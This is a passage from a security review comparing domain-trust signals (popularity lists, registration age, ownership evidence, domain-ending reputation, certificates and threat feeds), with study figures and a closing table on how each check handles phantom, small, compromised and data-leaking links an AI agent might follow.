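DomainHarvester instead starts with known companies and collects the domains they link to. Chiba and colleagues looked up the websites of the world's 2,000 largest companies and of 3,735 companies listed in Tokyo. Each week their software followed links through these sites, up to three steps from the home page, and visited each outside domain once.

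The software then compared the results with the previous week's. It rejected a domain if its DNS servers had changed, its certificate had expired, its page didn't load, more than half of the links to it had disappeared, or it was parked. A machine-learning model learned what the rejected domains had in common and removed any other domain that it estimated had at least a 10% chance of being untrustworthy.

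| Week of 25 November 2022 | Global companies | Japanese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Domains found | 103,255 | 98,108 |
| Rejected by the weekly comparison | 1,498 | 1,925 |
| Removed by the model | 86,619 | 79,200 |
| Kept | 13,640 | 15,058 |
| Kept, and missing from Tranco's top million | 7,382 | 13,663 |

The columns don't add up because the team also set some domains aside to train the model.

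The model had a precision of 92.6% and a recall of 82.7% in recognising global domains that the weekly comparison had rejected. These figures do not measure how many domains on the final list deserved trust. In a more direct test using VirusTotal, at least five scanners flagged 5 of the 13,640 global domains (0.04%) and one of the 15,058 Japanese ones, compared with 16 of Tranco's top 10,000 (0.16%). Scanners may check little-visited sites less often, although the team requested new scans for many of them.

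The model may have contributed little to this result. Five or more scanners flagged 36 of the 86,619 global domains it removed, which is also 0.04%. The links from large companies therefore seem to explain most of the low rate, and the model probably removed tens of thousands of harmless sites.

The list was also unstable. The Japanese version had 46,385 domains on 11 November, 2,703 a week later and 15,058 the week after that. Chiba's team wanted the list to change quickly, but an agent using it as an allowlist would have lost access to most of the listed sites in the first week.

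An attacker could get onto the list by breaking into a company's website and adding a link, or by buying an expired domain that a company still links to. New DNS servers would cause a rejection, but only in the week of the change, so the domain could later return to the list if nobody removed the old link.

### Registration age

A registration date shows only how long the current registration has existed, but it is useful because attackers often use domains soon after buying them. Mashood and Nabeel had registration dates for 1,158,280 domains that they attributed to attackers. When the domains first appeared on VirusTotal, 29.9% were less than a week old, half were under 60 days old, and a tenth were older than 403 days.

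These figures overstate how well an age rule works, because the study automatically classifies malicious domains over three years old as compromised. The last column of the table includes those 159,291 domains.

| Block domains younger than | Attacker-registered domains stopped | All malicious domains of known age stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 30% | 26% |
| 60 days | 50% | 44% |
| 403 days | 90% | 79% |

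The popularity rule would have stopped 99.7% of the malicious domains in the same study. However, an age rule would accept a village school's ten-year-old website, which the popularity rule would probably block. An age rule may also stop more than the table shows, since some victims probably visited these domains before they appeared on VirusTotal.

Most new domains aren't malicious. *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026), by the consulting firm Interisle, covers nearly 85 million domains registered in 2025 under generic endings such as .com. By mid-May 2026, 10% of them were on blocklists, and Interisle estimates that criminals bought about 20%. An age rule would therefore block at least four harmless new domains for each malicious one. The ratio could differ for an agent, because many new domains have no content and few pages link to them.

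Unit 42's *Strategically Aged Domain Detection* advises customers to block domains for 32 days after registration, but notes that some attackers register domains long before using them, partly to evade reputation checks. Dormant domains can be dangerous even if they are old. Krebs on Security reported in December 2025 that most parked domains now serve malicious content.

### Domains with a previous owner

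An attacker can also buy a domain with a history. According to Infoblox, nearly 20% of new registrations under generic top-level domains are for names that a previous owner let expire. Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes of the Past*, found 1.5 million such re-registrations in 32 days in 2025. Infoblox's customers looked up 66,000 of these domains. About 43,000 of those 66,000 were already in the company's threat data, and the team used a classifier to label more than 9,000 of the rest as malicious, most often gambling sites.

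An age rule can catch a re-registered domain that a popularity list may miss, because a new registration normally has a new date even if the old visitors keep coming. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) describes attackers who re-registered the domain of an analytics service that had closed in 2014. More than 40 online shops still loaded its script, which the attackers replaced with code that stole card numbers. The paper proposes blocking scripts and other resources from recently registered domains, which would have blocked the malicious script.

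The rule depends on having the right date. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* obtained dates from official registration records for only 62.4% of its phishing domains. Adding sources such as passive DNS raised this to 76.3%, but the first lookup in passive DNS may date from a previous owner and make a re-registered domain look old. A domain sold before it expires, as polyfill.io was, usually keeps its original registration date.

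Outdated evidence of ownership can cause similar errors in IOBHunter. Infoblox's *Sable Squirrel* (2026) describes a criminal group with more than 10,000 domains and an estimated $7 million to spend on them. The group has bought domains that once belonged to US government agencies, Fortune 100 companies and major charities. If a government page still mentions one of these domains, IOBHunter could accept the domain. Liu's team acknowledge the problem and suggest watching for changes in registration dates, which WHOIS still shows.

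That wouldn't help if an attacker took control without registering the domain again. Security MEA's *Infoblox Threat Intel Identifies New Malicious DNS Threat Actors Linked To Domain* reports that Infoblox identified 800,000 domains with vulnerable DNS settings and attackers had hijacked about 70,000 of them. *Domijn* (2026) found that companies that sell and manage domains often implemented two-factor login badly, which could give attackers another route. In both cases, the owner and age on record could stay the same.

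### The reputation of domain endings

Some domain endings attract far more abuse than others. In *Not What It Used To Be*, Szurdi, Ramesh and colleagues classified 343 million domains using data from Palo Alto Networks and grouped generic endings by launch date.

| Endings | Malicious, June 2021 | Malicious, September 2025 | Legitimate content, September 2025 | Average of the cheapest prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
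| Generic, before 2012 | 1.4% | 3.8% | 73.8% | $7.76 |
| Generic, 2012–2015 | 1.6% | 11.6% | 49.3% | $2.91 |
| Generic, 2016–2020 | 2.4% | 14.5% | 49.8% | $2.55 |
| Generic, 2021–2025 | 1.1% | 23.8% | 26.6% | $1.79 |
| Country codes | 1.2% | 2.8% | 80.9% | $10.42 |

The remaining domains were parked or had too little content to classify, and an agent is unlikely to visit many of them. Excluding them, 47% of domains under the newest endings were malicious, compared with 5% under the oldest generic endings.

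The reputation of a domain ending does not show whether an individual domain is safe, and it can change quickly. In 2021 the newest endings had the lowest malicious share of any group, so a developer relying on those figures would have treated them as the safest. Much of the later increase in that share came from hundreds of thousands of automatically generated names under .sbs between February and September 2025.

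Attackers can avoid a domain ending with a bad reputation by paying a little more for another. In Mashood and Nabeel's study, 31% of the attacker-registered domains ended in .com and 17% in .top, .cc or .xyz, so blocking those last three endings would have missed more than four-fifths of the domains. Attackers also switch endings when prices change. After the company Freenom stopped giving away domains in 2023, the number of phishing domains under .tk fell from 10,931 in 2022 to 52 in 2024. From 2021 to 2024, the number under .cn rose from 764 to 7,060.

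### Official registers and certificates

A few domain endings, such as .gov for US government bodies, work as official registers because only eligible organisations can use them. A company could similarly publish a list of its own domains for agents to check. Such a list would be strong evidence against look-alikes, but none of these studies tests one for checking links. Ready-made lists may also be hard to find, since Chiba's team had to identify all 5,735 company websites by hand.

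A register shows who is supposed to control a domain, so it shares IOBHunter's weakness when attackers break in. The hijacked CDC subdomain, for example, was under .gov. Szurdi's team cite a study of Dutch, Irish and Belgian domains in which stricter registration rules pushed attackers towards breaking into existing sites. An organisation may also let a domain expire and forget to remove it from its register, and a group like Sable Squirrel could then buy it.

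Certificates prove less than registers do. A browser uses a site's certificate to confirm that it has reached a server authorised for that domain and to encrypt the connection. Applicants for a standard certificate have to show that they control the domain, but not who they legally are. A fraudster can therefore get a valid certificate for a look-alike domain, often for free, and a hacked site already has one.

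Some certificates also name an organisation, which is better evidence of ownership, but many honest sites don't have that kind. A valid certificate doesn't show that a site is honest. DomainHarvester used certificates mainly as a sign of upkeep. An expired certificate suggests that nobody is looking after the site, and expired certificates caused 671 of the 1,498 rejections in its weekly comparison of the global domains.

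### Threat feeds

A threat feed is a regularly updated blocklist, such as Google Safe Browsing. A listing shows that somebody has found evidence of harm, though the evidence may be wrong or out of date. If a new domain isn't listed, that is very little evidence that it is safe.

*Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* compares seven phishing feeds, not including Safe Browsing. The median time from registration to listing was 16.3 days for attacker-registered domains, but it varied widely with the brand they imitated. Fake US Postal Service domains took a median of 1.4 days, and fake Microsoft domains 440 days. After the Anti-Phishing Working Group listed a domain, OpenPhish and PhishTank typically took another four days to list it.

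These delays start at registration, so they include any time a domain spent unused before the attack. For a hacked site, they also include its legitimate use before the break-in, so the 86-day median for compromised domains doesn't measure how long the break-ins went unnoticed.

Feeds miss many malicious domains. Interisle estimates that there were 16.8 million malicious registrations in 2025, about twice the 8.5 million that blocklists had included by May 2026. Interisle expects the blocklists to add some of the missing domains later.

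Feeds also list harmless sites. Liu's team found 23,949 domains that the vendor had blocked only because of outside feeds and later cleared after a complaint. Half of all complaints about the vendor's blocks came more than 120 days after detection, so a mistake can last for months. Feeds that agree are not always independent, because one company's detections can spread to others. Liu's team suspect this happens between their vendor and VirusTotal.

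Attackers usually get around a feed by continually buying new domains. In Mashood and Nabeel's study, 78% of the attacker-registered domains were bought in batches of at least five through the same registrar on the same day, and the largest batch had 2,168. Attackers can also show security scanners an empty page or redirect them to Google. Some of the vendor's customers mistook these empty pages and redirects for evidence that a domain was harmless.

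### Five checks on four kinds of link

The table compares these checks with the popularity rule and with the provenance checks that OpenAI and Anthropic use. It assumes a popularity cut-off of 500,000 on Tranco, an age limit of 60 days and an ownership check that accepts only domains for which IOBHunter finds trusted evidence. An attacker has just registered the phantom domain for the first time. The compromised site is old, and the attack uses a page whose address was already public.

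"M" marks a result based on measurements of similar domains, and "R" marks one based on reasoning. The measurements come from different samples, since no study ran all five checks on the same links. Only 8 of the 2,051 compromised sites in IOBHunter's trial were in Tranco's top million, so the ownership result for compromised sites comes almost entirely from unpopular ones. Nobody has measured how any of the checks performs on the links in the last column.

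| Check | New phantom domain | Small legitimate site | Compromised popular site | Listed domain with private data in the address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Blocks (M) | Often blocks (M) | Accepts (R) | Accepts (R) |
| Exact-address provenance | Blocks until a crawler or search engine finds it (R) | Accepts if the address is already known (R) | Accepts (R) | Blocks (R) |
| Ownership | Usually blocks, for lack of evidence (M) | Accepts some, blocks many (M) | Accepts (M) | Accepts if the owner is known (R) |
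| Registration age | Blocks for 60 days (R) | Accepts after 60 days (R) | Accepts (R) | Accepts if the domain is old enough (R) |
| Threat feeds | Accepts until listed, often for days or weeks (M) | Nearly always accepts (M) | Accepts until listed (R) | Accepts unless the domain is listed as harmful (R) |
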